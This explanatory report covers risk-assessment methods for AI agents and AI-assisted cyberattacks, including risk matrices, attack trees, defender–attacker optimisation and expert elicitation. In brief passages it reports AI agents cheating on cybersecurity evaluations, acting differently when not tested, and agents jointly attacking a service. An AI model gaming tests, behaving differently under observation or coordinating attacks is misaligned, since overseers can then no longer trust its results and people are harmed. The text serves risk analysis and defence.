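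A more capable model doesn't necessarily try to cheat more often. CyberScoop reports that AISI found no relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, but that the problem could still worsen even if the rate stayed constant. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found a weak tendency for models to exploit flaws in a task more often when they reasoned for longer, though the effect differed substantially between models. A more capable agent should make fewer honest mistakes. Assessors should therefore rate mistakes and deliberate rule-breaking separately, because an upgrade may make mistakes less likely and rule-breaking more damaging.

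Likelihood and severity can also rise together within a single deployment. Nagaraj and Lee simulated 500,000 customer sessions in which an attacker interferes with the agent 3% of the time. The interference makes harmful actions more likely and the damage more widespread and harder to undo. Multiplying the average values of these factors gives an expected loss of $838 per session, but the average loss in the simulation is $1,775. The figures are illustrative, but Cox found the same mistake in multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence as if they were independent.

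### A matrix designed for agents

Despite these problems, *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) keeps a qualitative matrix for assessing agents. An analyst first maps the agent's tools, data and connections, then asks the owner to rate how bad it would be, from low to moderate to high, if each asset were exposed, corrupted or disabled. The analyst then works out how each harm could happen and rates its likelihood on the same three levels, taking existing safeguards into account. The likelihood of an attack depends partly on the attacker's skill, while the likelihood of a harm without an attacker depends on how likely the agent is to go wrong by itself.

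Van hamme and colleagues apply the method to OpenClaw, a personal AI agent. In their example, the agent helps a developer run a booking service. In response to a routine request, it writes a command to update the database but leaves out the condition that limits the update to certain records. This could corrupt customers' bookings and trigger mistaken refunds. They rate the risk High, with a score of 6. If the agent has read-only access to the database, it can't carry out the command, and the score falls to 3, or Moderate.

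MATRA's main benefit is that it directs attention to what the agent can do. Removing the agent's permission to change the database works whether the agent would have made a mistake, cheated or behaved differently because nobody was testing it. The developer can choose this remedy without knowing how often any of these happens. But the agent can then no longer update bookings, and the score doesn't account for that loss.

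The scale also has no zero. The scores match the product of two labels from 1 to 3, so a harm with high impact can't score below 3 even when a safeguard makes it impossible. The likelihood levels don't specify a number of tasks or a period of time, either. If one database request in 5,000 went wrong, the likelihood might seem low, but a developer who made 20 requests on each of 250 working days would have a 63% chance of at least one error in a year.

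When a harm requires several things to go wrong, MATRA uses the likelihood of the least likely one. For two independent events with a 10% chance each, this gives 10%, which is cautious because both would happen only 1% of the time. If the same cause produces both events, 10% is correct, so the rule suits agents, whose failures often share a cause. When several routes can lead to a harm, MATRA uses only the likelihood of the most likely route. Van hamme and colleagues acknowledge that this may underestimate the risk when several moderately likely routes interact, so they also have the analyst review all the routes together. They have demonstrated MATRA only on a single agent and expect that it may need extending for agents that communicate.

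They suggest that test results could improve the likelihood ratings, which currently rely on expert judgement. *AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a grid to plan such tests. Its rows are five ways for trouble to start, including the agent's own limitations, and its columns are seven kinds of damage. Each cell describes something to test, so filling it in doesn't require guessing a likelihood. The researchers ran twelve models with working tools in a controlled environment and recorded what happened.

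### What repeated runs can measure

Likelihood is much easier to estimate for an AI agent than for a human attacker because researchers can run the same agent thousands of times. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that AISI ran each model 475 times on its cybersecurity tests, and that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs. If the runs were independent, the margin of error is about three percentage points either way, far smaller than anyone could achieve for a terrorist group. When a developer changes the model, testers can measure the rate again.

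Detecting rarer failures takes many more runs. If an agent has probability p of failing on each independent run, the chance of seeing no failures falls to 5% after about 3/p runs. After 475 runs without a failure, a tester could be 95% confident that the failure rate was below about 0.6%. Showing with the same confidence that the rate was below one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

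Few developers would pay for three million realistic tests, but a service that handles ten million tasks a day reaches that number in just over seven hours. Data from real use also avoids the problem that tests differ from real use. Relying on it works for harms that the company can notice and afford, such as mistaken refunds, but not for a catastrophe, because waiting for data would mean letting the catastrophe happen.

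Researchers can also measure how an agent reacts to being assessed. They can give identical copies of it the same task and change only one sentence in the prompt, as peralice did, or only what the copies believe about the grader, as Højmark and colleagues did. They can't test the same burglar in this way, once with and once without knowledge of the new lock. But these experiments reveal only the reactions researchers think to test for, and a new model may react differently, as the two versions of Fable did.

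For the worst outcomes, developers still rely on judgement. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour as "low", up from "very low" previously. Anthropic attributes the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. The ratings don't show whether its best estimate of the probability rose, or by how much.

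## Attack trees and planning for the attacker's best reply

An attack tree is a diagram that starts with the attacker's goal and breaks it down into steps, some of which are alternatives and some of which must all be completed. Unlike a rating such as "low", it shows which routes to the harm the assessors considered. If each step has a cost or a probability, an analyst can also work out which route an attacker is likely to choose, and which one comes next if the defender blocks it.

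### Opening a safe

Attack trees grew out of fault trees, which engineers use to trace an accident back to the parts that failed. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) dates the first such tree for security to 1991 and the name "attack tree" to 1998. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) explains the method using a safe as the example.

The attackers' goal is to open the safe. They can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so they can open it later. Any one of these is enough, so the goal is an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop on the owner. This is an AND node because the attackers must both listen to a conversation and get the owner to say the combination. The steps at the bottom, which the analyst doesn't break down further, are the leaves.

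If each leaf has a cost, an OR node costs as much as its cheapest branch, and an AND node costs the sum of its branches. In Schneier's tree, the cheapest attack without special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to someone who knows the combination. He then supposes that paying this person a higher salary raises the necessary bribe to $80,000. The cheapest attack of this kind then rises only to $60,000, presumably because the attackers hire thugs to threaten the person instead.

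An analyst using the tree also has to state who the attacker is. Graduate students who test a system's security rarely resort to bribery or blackmail, so an analyst who worries only about them can ignore those branches. Organised criminals can pay for expensive attacks and may accept the risk of prison.

Schneier's tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email, shows why it helps to see all the routes of attack together. Recording what the victim types is much easier than breaking even a 1,024-bit key, so a 2,048-bit key adds almost no protection, though people worried about which length to use.

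### Strengthening one path out of two

Suppose an attacker can reach a goal by path A, which costs $10,000, or by path B, which needs two steps costing $6,000 and $8,000. The tree gives these results:

| Situation | Path A | Path B | Cheapest attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | $10,000 | $6,000 + $8,000 = $14,000 | A, $10,000 |
| Defender strengthens A | $50,000 | $14,000 | B, $14,000 |
| AI helps with B, no defence | $10,000 | $6,000 + $2,000 = $8,000 | B, $8,000 |
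| AI helps with B, defender strengthens A | $50,000 | $8,000 | B, $8,000 |

Strengthening the defense against A makes that attack five times as expensive. A matrix that rates A alone would show a large improvement, perhaps from Probable to Remote. But the attacker switches to B, so the cheapest attack costs only 40% more than before. Any money the defender spends on raising the cost of A above $14,000 is wasted unless B also becomes harder.

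If AI cuts the cost of B's second step to $2,000, B becomes the cheapest path before the defender has bought anything, so strengthening A achieves nothing. An analyst who has kept the tree can see this by changing one number.

Raising the attacker's cost slightly can still be worthwhile if it makes the attack unprofitable. In *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, Buldas, Laud and colleagues estimate the cost and success probability of attacks, then use elementary game theory to study how secure an institution is against attackers who want to make money. Suppose the defender has strengthened A, and path B succeeds 40% of the time and brings in $30,000 when it does, for an expected income of $12,000. If the attack costs $14,000, the attacker loses $2,000 on average and has no reason to try. If AI help makes one step cheaper and lowers the total cost to $8,000,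 the attacker makes an average profit of $4,000, and the likelihood of an attack could jump from almost nothing to near certainty.

### When the simple rules give the right answer

Mauw and Oostdijk gave an exact definition of attack trees in *Foundations of Attack Trees* (2005). They define an attack as a collection of steps that the attacker must complete, and a tree as a way of writing down a set of attacks. The two-path tree represents two attacks, one made up of A and the other of both steps of B. Trees with different shapes are equivalent if they represent the same attacks, so a calculation should give the same answer for all equivalent trees.

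Mauw and Oostdijk found a condition that guarantees this when an analyst works upwards from the leaves. Write ∇ for the rule at an OR node and Δ for the rule at an AND node. The order and grouping of the branches must not matter, and Δ must distribute over ∇:

x Δ (y ∇ z) = (x Δ y) ∇ (x Δ z)

For costs, this becomes x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z), which is always true. An attacker who pays for one step and then the cheaper of two others spends the same as one who chooses the cheaper of the two complete attacks.

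Mauw and Oostdijk show that the cost of blocking every attack, which a defender might also want to know, fails the condition. Suppose two attacks both begin with a stolen badge, which costs $3,000 to prevent, and then follow separate routes that cost $4,000 each to block. The calculated cost is $3,000 in a tree that shows the badge once, but $6,000 in an equivalent tree that lists each attack in full, because the second calculation counts the same badge protection twice.

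Probabilities need more care than costs, because the right rule depends on what the attacker does and on whether the steps are independent:

| Question | OR node | AND node |
|---|---|---|
| What does the cheapest attack cost? | Lowest cost | Sum of the costs |
| How much skill does the easiest attack need? | Lowest level | Highest level |
| How probable is success if the attacker picks the best path? | Highest probability | Product, if independent |
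| How probable is success if the attacker tries every path? | 1 − product of the chances of failure, if independent | Product, if independent |

Suppose an attack has two steps and each succeeds half the time. If the steps are independent, the attack succeeds 25% of the time. If both steps succeed whenever the guard is asleep and fail otherwise, the attack succeeds 50% of the time. Independence also matters at an OR node if the attacker can try more than one path. With a 30% chance on one path and a 40% chance on another, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7 × 0.6 = 58% if the paths are independent. The chance could be as low as 40% if the same alarm tends to stop both.

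Multiplying probabilities gives only an approximation when the graph of attack steps contains loops, according to *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020). An exact answer requires the joint probabilities of the related events. One remedy is to turn the tree into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which each event's probability can depend on other events, using a procedure described in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2013). The analyst can then give an attack step one probability if the guard is awake and another if the guard is asleep, but has to estimate more numbers.

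Many attack trees are not strictly trees, because one step can serve several branches. In an example from *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022), a pickpocket can succeed by skill or by luck, but has to walk next to the victim either way. Shared steps can make even the cost calculation wrong. If both halves of an AND node need the same $5,000 badge, adding their costs counts the badge twice and overstates the cost of the attack by $5,000. *Efficient Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2021) explains that a calculation at one node uses only information from below it, so it can't account for a neighbouring branch that uses the same step.

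An analyst can avoid these errors, but doing so may take much more computation. Suppose an attack requires ten subgoals, with three ways of reaching each and no shared steps. There are 3^10 = 59,049 different attacks, but the analyst can find the cheapest by adding up the cheapest option for each subgoal. This shortcut doesn't work when subgoals share steps. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that finding a minimal attack is then NP-hard, meaning that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. Their method first converts the tree into a more compact diagram, which usually stays small in practice but can grow exponentially. Rules that use only the highest or lowest value, such as the one for skill, still work on trees with shared steps, because counting the same step twice doesn't change a maximum or minimum.

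### Adding defences to the tree

A plain attack tree contains only the attacker's moves. *Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and colleagues) allows defensive measures at any level, so the diagram can also show how an attacker might get round a defence. In the two-path case, for example, the defender might protect A with an alarm that the attacker can disable for $3,000. Path A then costs $13,000 and is still the cheapest. If the defender adds a backup battery that raises the cost of disabling the alarm to $9,000, A costs $19,000 and the attacker switches to B, which costs $14,000. The battery adds $6,000 to the cost of A but only $1,000 to the cost of the cheapest attack. *Quantitative Questions on Attack–Defense Trees* (Kordy, Mauw and Schweitzer, 2012) sets out how to calculate such values from the bottom of the tree up.

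Attack trees describe how an attack could happen, but usually not how much harm it would do. Unger and colleagues reviewed 33 graphical methods for modelling attacks and defences and found none with all seven features they considered necessary for a full risk assessment. To let users calculate a risk value, they added countermeasures and consequences to attack graphs, which resemble attack trees but let a step lead to several others.

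An attacker who never reaches the final goal may still do a lot of damage on the way, so *Cost-damage analysis of attack trees* (2023) assigns damage to intermediate steps as well as to the goal. An analyst who looked only for the cheapest complete attack would miss that damage.

### Choosing a defence before the attacker replies

To choose between defences, the defender has to compare what would happen after each one. Cox recommends two-level optimisation as an alternative to multiplying threat, vulnerability and consequence. For each possible defence, the defender predicts the attacker's best response, and then picks the defence that leads to the smallest loss:

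min over d of L(d, r(d)), where r(d) is the attack a that maximises U(d, a)

Here d is a defence, L(d, a) is the defender's loss if the attacker answers it with attack a, and U(d, a) is what that attack is worth to the attacker. Not attacking counts as one of the possible replies. If some defences cost more than others, L should include their cost.

Suppose the defender from the two-path example has $40,000 to spend, and each dollar spent on a path raises the attacker's cost of using it by a dollar. An attack by path A would cost the defender $200,000, and one by path B would cost $100,000. The attacker always succeeds, gains the same amount from either path, and does not attack if both paths cost more than that gain.

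| Defence | Cost of A | Cost of B | Reply and loss if the gain is $25,000 | Reply and loss if the gain is $60,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All on A | $50,000 | $14,000 | B, $100,000 | B, $100,000 |
| All on B | $10,000 | $54,000 | A, $200,000 | A, $200,000 |
| Split equally | $30,000 | $34,000 | None, $0 | A, $200,000 |

If the attacker would gain $25,000, the defender should split the money between A and B, which makes both paths unprofitable. If the attacker would gain $60,000, the best of these defences is to spend everything on A, which pushes the attacker towards B, the less harmful path. Spending only $5,000 on A would have the same effect, since A would then cost the attacker $15,000 and B $14,000.

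The defender never has to estimate the likelihood of an attack on A in advance, because the calculation produces it. That likelihood changes with the defence, and two-level planning accounts for this change, which an exact percentage does not. But the defender has to know what the attacker wants, and in this example a wrong guess about the attacker's gain leads to the wrong defence.

The attacker must also know what each path costs. An attacker who hasn't noticed that A has become more expensive may still try it. The defender's model therefore has to cover both what attackers want and what they can find out.

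Robust optimisation is a way to choose when the attacker's aims are uncertain. The defender lists a set of attack probabilities that are plausible after each defence, assumes the worst of them, and picks the defence whose worst case is least bad:

min over d of [max over p in P(d) of Σ p(a) × L(d, a)]

P(d) is the set of plausible probabilities after defence d, and the sum runs over all the attacks. If the defender knows only that the gain is either $25,000 or $60,000, the chance of an attack on A after a split could be anything from 0 to 100%. The worst case after a split is a loss of $200,000, compared with $100,000 if all the money goes on A, so the robust choice is to spend it all on A. The defender in Brown and Cox's example uses the same reasoning to split the budget, because that saves the most lives in the worst case.

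The answer depends on how wide the set is. If the defender has good evidence that the chance of facing the $60,000 attacker is at most 40%, the worst case for splitting the money falls to 0.4 × $200,000 = $80,000, and splitting becomes the robust choice. If the set is too wide, the defender spends money on protection against very unlikely attackers, but narrowing it too far may leave out the real attacker.

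Adversarial risk analysis goes further and puts a probability distribution on the attacker's choices. The defender assigns probabilities to the attacker's possible aims, resources and beliefs, then works out the best reply for each combination. Adding up the probabilities of the combinations that lead to each attack gives p(a | d), the probability of attack a after defence d. The defender then minimises the expected loss:

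min over d of Σ p(a | d) × L(d, a)

If the defender thinks there is a 30% chance that the gain is $60,000, splitting the money has an expected loss of 0.3 × $200,000 = $60,000, compared with $100,000 from spending it all on A. Splitting remains better until the chance reaches 50%. This resembles an ordinary expected-loss calculation, except that the defender recalculates the attack probabilities for each defence. The 30% is still a judgement, and a defender with little evidence for it may prefer the robust choice.

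### RISKEE

Numerical attack trees don't automatically account for switching. Krisper recommends fully quantitative methods instead of matrices, and *RISKEE* (Krisper, Dobaj and colleagues, 2019) describes a tool for this. Experts draw a graph of attack steps and estimate ranges for how often attackers try each entrance, how likely they are to get through each step, and how much a successful attack would cost. The tool then runs a Monte Carlo simulation, drawing thousands of random values from these ranges and calculating the loss for each draw. The resulting curve shows the chance of losing more than any given amount, and managers can compare it with the losses they are willing to accept.

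In an example of the method, each step stops half of the attacks and a successful attack costs $1,000. Attackers try one entrance five times a year, a busier one ten times and another once. From each of the two busier entrances, an attack has to get through three steps, so the expected losses are:

5 × 0.5³ × $1,000 = $625 a year

10 × 0.5³ × $1,000 = $1,250 a year

Two routes from the remaining entrance add $187.50, bringing the total to $2,062.50. The simulation also gives a 90% range of about $600 to $5,000.

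If the defender closes the busiest entrance and the other estimates stay the same, the expected loss falls to $812.50. But if the attackers who tried that entrance ten times a year move to the next one, it gets 15 attempts a year and has an expected loss of $1,875. The total is then $2,062.50 again, so the defender has gained nothing. RISKEE takes the frequency of attacks as an input, so it won't predict this unless the experts estimate new frequencies for each defence. Krisper and colleagues say that users can refine the assessment while the system is running, which would correct the figures after the attackers had moved.

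### Building trees for cars

Marques and colleagues explain that carmakers following ISO/SAE 21434 can use attack trees to describe the attack paths to individual components. In *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles*, Ebrahimi, Striessnig and colleagues (2022) argue that ratings may be inaccurate when analysts list isolated threats without tracing how an attacker would get from the car's interfaces to the part at risk. Tracing these paths is difficult because a car has about 140 to 200 electronic control units, and the number of possible paths through them is very large. Ebrahimi and colleagues use ThreatGet, a tool that searches a model of the car's design for known patterns of weakness and joins them into paths. Engineers can rerun the search when they change the design.

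DefenseWeaver, the tool that scores attack steps on the standard's five factors, also builds the trees. It divides the design into single components with their connections. One language model proposes attacks on each component, another joins them into a tree and checks that they fit together, and a third rates their feasibility. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* compares its trees with those of seven human experts for four car systems, a drone and a ship's navigation system. The marks run from 1 to 4:

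| | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Fit with the actual system | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Average time | 0.43 minutes | 36.12 minutes |

The same seven experts gave the marks, although none marked their own trees. Their marks show whether a tree looks good to a specialist, not whether its attacks would work. Tests on real cars are better evidence. The developers report 11 practical attack paths confirmed by penetration testing, in which testers try to break in. In two of the 11, however, the testers connected to a debugging port but couldn't read the protected software, so at most nine were complete attacks.

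In two of the cars, an attacker could go from the entertainment system through the gateway to the computer that controls the doors. One gateway ran an old version of an encryption library with a known flaw. The other ran a newer version but had an exposed debugging connection. Some of the experts missed that connection because they treated the two cars too much alike. DefenseWeaver found a different attack for each car and rated the feasibility medium for one and high for the other.

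Language models are less reliable on the middle steps of an attack. In *GARAGE*, Pi, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether eight models could reconstruct four published attacks on cars, with ten attempts per model and attack. For each attack, they removed reports of it from the system's database and hid the car's name. The main score is out of 100, and one wrong step cancels the marks for every later step. The three proprietary models averaged 59.0 and the five open-weight models 39.2.

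The models almost always covered how an attacker gets in (95%) and the final effect on the car (98.8%). They covered only 15% of the steps in which the attacker runs code on the car's computers, because these depend on details of each car's software. Those details also largely determine how much time and skill an attack needs, so Pi and colleagues leave feasibility ratings to human experts. Stronger models released since the experiment may get more of these steps right.

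The scores have other weaknesses. Claude 4.5 Sonnet marked all the answers and also came first, with 64.8. Removing the database changed the scores by less than 1.2 points, which suggests that the models relied heavily on their training. They may have read about well-known attacks such as the one on the Jeep Cherokee, so the results could overstate how well they would find a new attack.

An attack tree becomes more useful when engineers test its branches, because a test that runs can replace a guess about a leaf with a result. Khule, Marksteiner and colleagues (2025), in *STAF*, use language models to turn vehicle attack trees into test programs. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1, their system produced 22 distinct tests, compared with nine from the model alone. With DeepSeek-V3, however, the score for whether the tests would run fell from 4.17 out of 10 to zero. These scores come from only three test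 programs per setting.

### What a tree can leave out

Schneier admits that people can always forget an attack, and recommends passing the tree to others over several months so that they can add to it. Any error from a missing branch makes the system look safer than it is. If the two-path tree lacks a path C that costs $5,000, the cheapest attack costs $5,000 whatever the defender does to A and B. The figure at the top of a tree is therefore an upper limit on the cost of the cheapest attack, provided the leaf values are right. Krisper also warns that numerical methods are no better than matrices at revealing a factor that everyone has overlooked.

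Leaf values are often guesses, and their errors can multiply. If an attack has five independent steps and the analyst gives each a 50% chance of success when the true figure is 70%, the calculated chance that the whole attack succeeds is about 3%, when it is really about 17%. A tree still shows which guesses matter. In the two-path example, once A costs $50,000, an analyst should check the two costs on path B before refining the estimate for A.

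Two-level planning also fails if the attacker doesn't choose the reply the model predicts. Someone who wants revenge may pay $50,000 to use path A when path B would cost $14,000. Schneier notes that terrorists may be willing to die for their goal, so the threat of prison does little to deter them. An analyst can include such people by changing U, but only after realising that they might attack.

Even the developer of an AI agent may not know its goals. A cautious developer can assume that the agent will do whatever causes the most harm, and so replace U with L in the formula. The safeguards then don't depend on a guess about the agent's motives, though the developer may spend resources preventing actions that the agent would never take. The developer still needs a full list of what the agent could do. A tree drawn for a single agent would have lacked some of the branches open to the OpenAI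 agents that attacked Hugging Face together.

Finally, a tree whose leaves carry ordinal scores has the same faults as the matrix. DefenseWeaver scores a path by its hardest step, so a path with one step that succeeds half the time can get the same score as a path with ten such steps, although the chance of completing all ten is about 0.1% if they are independent. The score then goes into the standard's matrix, where an improvement that raises the cost of the cheapest attack from $10,000 to $14,000 may not change the level.

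## Turning expert judgement into probabilities

Attack trees and planning formulas need numbers, and for attacks that have rarely or never happened, those numbers have to come from people's judgement. Expert elicitation is a structured way to get and combine such estimates. It has experts answer the same precise question, state how unsure they are and hear other people's reasons before settling on a figure, though it can't supply knowledge they lack.

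### Asking twice

The organiser first defines the event and the period, because experts asked "How likely is a serious AI-assisted cyberattack?" may each imagine a different attack. A more specific question, such as "How many attempts will a ten-person ransomware gang make in a year?", makes this much less likely.

In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues at SaferAI (2025) use a procedure called IDEA ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). They first give the experts advice on forecasting and practice exercises. Each expert then works alone and gives four numbers per question: a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lies between those two values. For example, an expert might give a best guess of 70% and be 90% confident that the truth is between 25% and 90%. Next, the experts discuss their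 reasons, with skilled forecasters asking questions. Each expert then answers again alone, and the organiser combines these second answers.

The simplest way to combine experts' estimates is to average them. If one expert answers 10% and another 50%, the average is 30%, which neither of them believes. Murray and colleagues instead use a simulation that picks an expert at random for each run and uses that person's answers. The average is still 30%, but the results also show the disagreement.

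An organiser can test the experts with questions that have known answers. If only half of someone's 90% ranges contain the right answer, the ranges are too narrow. For yes-or-no events, the Brier score is the square of the gap between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. Some organisers give more weight to experts who score well, but Murray and colleagues weight everyone equally.

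Scores are much less useful for forecasts of catastrophes. If no catastrophe happens this year, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0001 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000001. Both scores are almost perfect, although the first forecast is ten times the second. An organiser has to hope that people who forecast well on ordinary questions also forecast catastrophes well.

### One ransomware scenario

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) apply the method to nine kinds of cyberattack. They define each scenario by its attacker, target and means of attack. In the scenario they describe in most detail, gangs of about ten people exploit a flaw in an internet-facing system at a firm with 75–250 employees. The gangs copy the firm's data, encrypt its files and demand a ransom.

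The expected loss is the product of four factors. Without AI, the best guesses give:

10 gangs × 200 attempts each × 6.4% chance of success × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The 6.4% is itself the product of nine steps:

| Step | Low (5th percentile) | Best guess | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break in | 25% | 60% | 90% |
| Run malicious programs | 20% | 50% | 90% |
| Gain administrator rights | 25% | 70% | 90% |
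| Map the network | 70% | 85% | 95% |
| Spread to other machines | 50% | 65% | 80% |
| Gather the data | 75% | 90% | 95% |
| Keep remote control | 80% | 90% | 100% |
| Copy the data out | 70% | 85% | 90% |
| Encrypt the files | 60% | 80% | 90% |

Each figure assumes that the gang has completed the earlier steps, so multiplying them is valid even though the steps are related.

Multiplying all the low values gives a 0.1% chance of success, and multiplying all the high ones gives 43%. The other factors are uncertain too, with 1 to 40 gangs, 75 to 500 attempts each and a loss of $0.35 million to $1.9 million per successful attack. Combining all the extremes gives an annual loss of about $29,000 to $16 billion. That range is too wide to be useful, and the estimates are very unlikely to all be wrong in the same direction. A Monte Carlo simulation like RISKEE's instead estimates how often each total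 occurs.

A smaller example shows how this works. Suppose the gangs certainly make 2,000 attempts. The chance of success is either 2% or 10%, and the loss per success is either $0.4 million or $1.6 million, with both values equally likely in each case. The expected yearly loss is then:

| Chance of success | $0.4 million each | $1.6 million each |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $16 million | $64 million |
| 10% | $80 million | $320 million |

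If the two uncertainties are unrelated, each total has a 25% chance and the average is $120 million. Three of the totals are below that average, and the fourth is far above it. But an expert who underestimates how often gangs succeed may also underestimate the damage they do. If the two errors always go together, only $16 million and $320 million remain possible, and the average rises to $168 million. Murray and colleagues partly allow for this by taking all the estimates in each simulation run from the same expert.

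The estimate of ten gangs rests on sparse data. The researchers start with about 700 groups that rent ransomware from its developers and assume that 200 of them are the right size. They estimate that 40% of these attack firms of this kind, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that remain break in through software flaws, which leaves about ten. But in the sources they consulted, the share of ransomware attacks that involve stolen data ranges from 30% to 96%. Replacing the second 40% with 96% would give about 22 gangs and more than double the expected loss.

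### Estimating what AI changes

To estimate the effect of AI, the researchers link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Cybench contains hacking puzzles, and BountyBench contains real software flaws that companies paid people to find. The researchers rank the tasks by difficulty and ask, for instance, how likely a gang is to gain administrator rights if a given task is the hardest its AI can solve. They repeat the question for five tasks of increasing difficulty, which links benchmark scores to probabilities. An earlier study, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), tried this with one benchmark and one factor. Red-team results could replace benchmarks, but they cost more and apply to only one AI model.

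This is a lot of work for the experts. With ten factors and five tasks, each person has to make 50 estimates, give a range and reasons for each, and then revise them. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and the nine who accepted covered only the small-firm ransomware scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer as five invented specialists, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible values.

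The nine experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of gangs, than about probabilities, perhaps partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. Their disagreement about quantities also grew as the tasks got harder. Some expected AI to bring in new gangs by supplying technical skill. Others replied that the main obstacle is getting accepted by a ransomware developer, since one developer, LockBit, had asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The experts also disagreed about whether an AI that is good at hacking would be any better at getting victims to pay. A single rating of "likely" would not have shown either of these disagreements.

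The researchers measured how strongly each expert tended to give wider ranges when their answers were further from everyone else's. The correlations ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts were not much less confident when their views were unusual. This doesn't show who was right, because the whole group could be wrong.

When Claude answered the same questions, its probabilities were within 6% of the experts' on average, but some of its quantities were up to 70% lower. The experts' estimates of how much AI would increase the total loss were much higher than Claude's, in some cases over ten times as high. The results for the other eight scenarios may therefore be too low.

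Turning a real model's test results into a level of ability is also difficult. The best system on BountyBench had solved five tasks, which the researchers' difficulty ranking placed 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47. They added these ranks to get 113. The ranks from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and including 15 would exceed 113, so they treated the system as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks. It had actually failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. The estimates therefore describe an AI with a different mix of abilities from the real one.

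### Results for the nine scenarios

The last column compares the expected loss with the best AI of October 2025 against the loss without AI:

| Attack | Attacker | Target | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirecting invoice payments by phishing | Amateur with up to $1,000 | Small firms, regional banks | Largest rise |
| Stealing data with bought passwords | 1–3 people with about $10,000 | Clinics, law firms, schools | Rise |
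| Stealing passwords to sell to other criminals | 1–3 people with about $10,000 | Firms with 50–250 employees | Rise |
| Overloading online services | About ten professionals with up to $1 million | Banks, telecoms companies | Rise |
| Ransomware | Gang of about ten with $1 million | Firms with 75–250 employees | Rise |
| Ransomware | Gang of about ten with $1 million | Firms with revenue of $250 million–$1 billion | Fall |
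| Sabotage | Leading state hackers | Electricity company with 500,000 customers | Rise |
| Sabotage | Leading state hackers | Electricity company with 7–9 million customers | Rise |
| Stealing weapons designs | A leading state's top unit | Large aerospace contractor | Fall |

No single factor explained the rises. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest cause, and Claude's reasons included the risk of attracting the police.

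The two falls are weak evidence that AI makes those attacks less harmful. Claude did argue that the tools of the time could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But it also gave narrower ranges than the estimates without AI, which can lower the average by itself. For quantities, the simulation calculates the average as:

(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) ÷ 6

If the lowest, most likely and highest values are 1, 10 and 100, the weighted average is 23.5. If they are 5, 10 and 15, it is 10. The average falls by more than half even though the most likely value hasn't changed.

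For ransomware against small firms, Claude's estimates give these yearly losses:

| AI available to the gangs | 5th percentile | Most likely | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of October 2025 | $8.8 million | $103 million | $1.75 billion |
| Able to solve all the benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

The top of the first range is about 200 times the bottom. If a regulator set a limit of $500 million a year, it could not tell from either row whether the loss exceeded that limit. The $103 million is not comparable with the earlier $102 million, which came from multiplying best guesses without a simulation. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact figures for decisions. AI models have also improved a great deal since October 2025, so the first row is out of date.

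### Bands of probability

Estimating only the order of magnitude is less demanding. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method from nuclear power and spaceflight. Assessors work through an AI system's abilities, knowledge and access to tools, trace how each could lead to harm, and place the likelihood and severity of that harm in broad numerical bands. They record their evidence and assumptions, and a workbook combines the results into a report card.

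Murray and colleagues describe the result as a ten-level risk matrix. Its final step is a matrix, so it still has the range compression that broad bands cause. It improves on an ordinary matrix mainly in how assessors choose the cell. They can estimate the probability that a dangerous capability exists, that someone misuses it if it does, and that the misuse causes harm, then multiply the three. For example, estimates of 50%, 10% and 2% give 0.1%. Another assessor can then see which estimate to challenge.

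Wisakanto and colleagues choose bands because new and rare disasters have little or no history from which to calculate exact probabilities. That is reasonable, but the uncertainty grows when assessors multiply the bands. If they know only that the three probabilities lie in the ranges 10–100%, 1–10% and 1–10%, the product could be anywhere from 0.001% to 1%, which is too wide a range for a single tenfold band.

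### A hundred points for each risk

A survey by MIT FutureTech, a research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, records more of each expert's opinion than a matrix does. It covers 24 risks from AI between 2025 and 2030. For each risk, experts spread 100 points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they think each level is. In one scenario, they assume that organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no measures against AI risks, and in a second, that practical, cost-effective measures are added.

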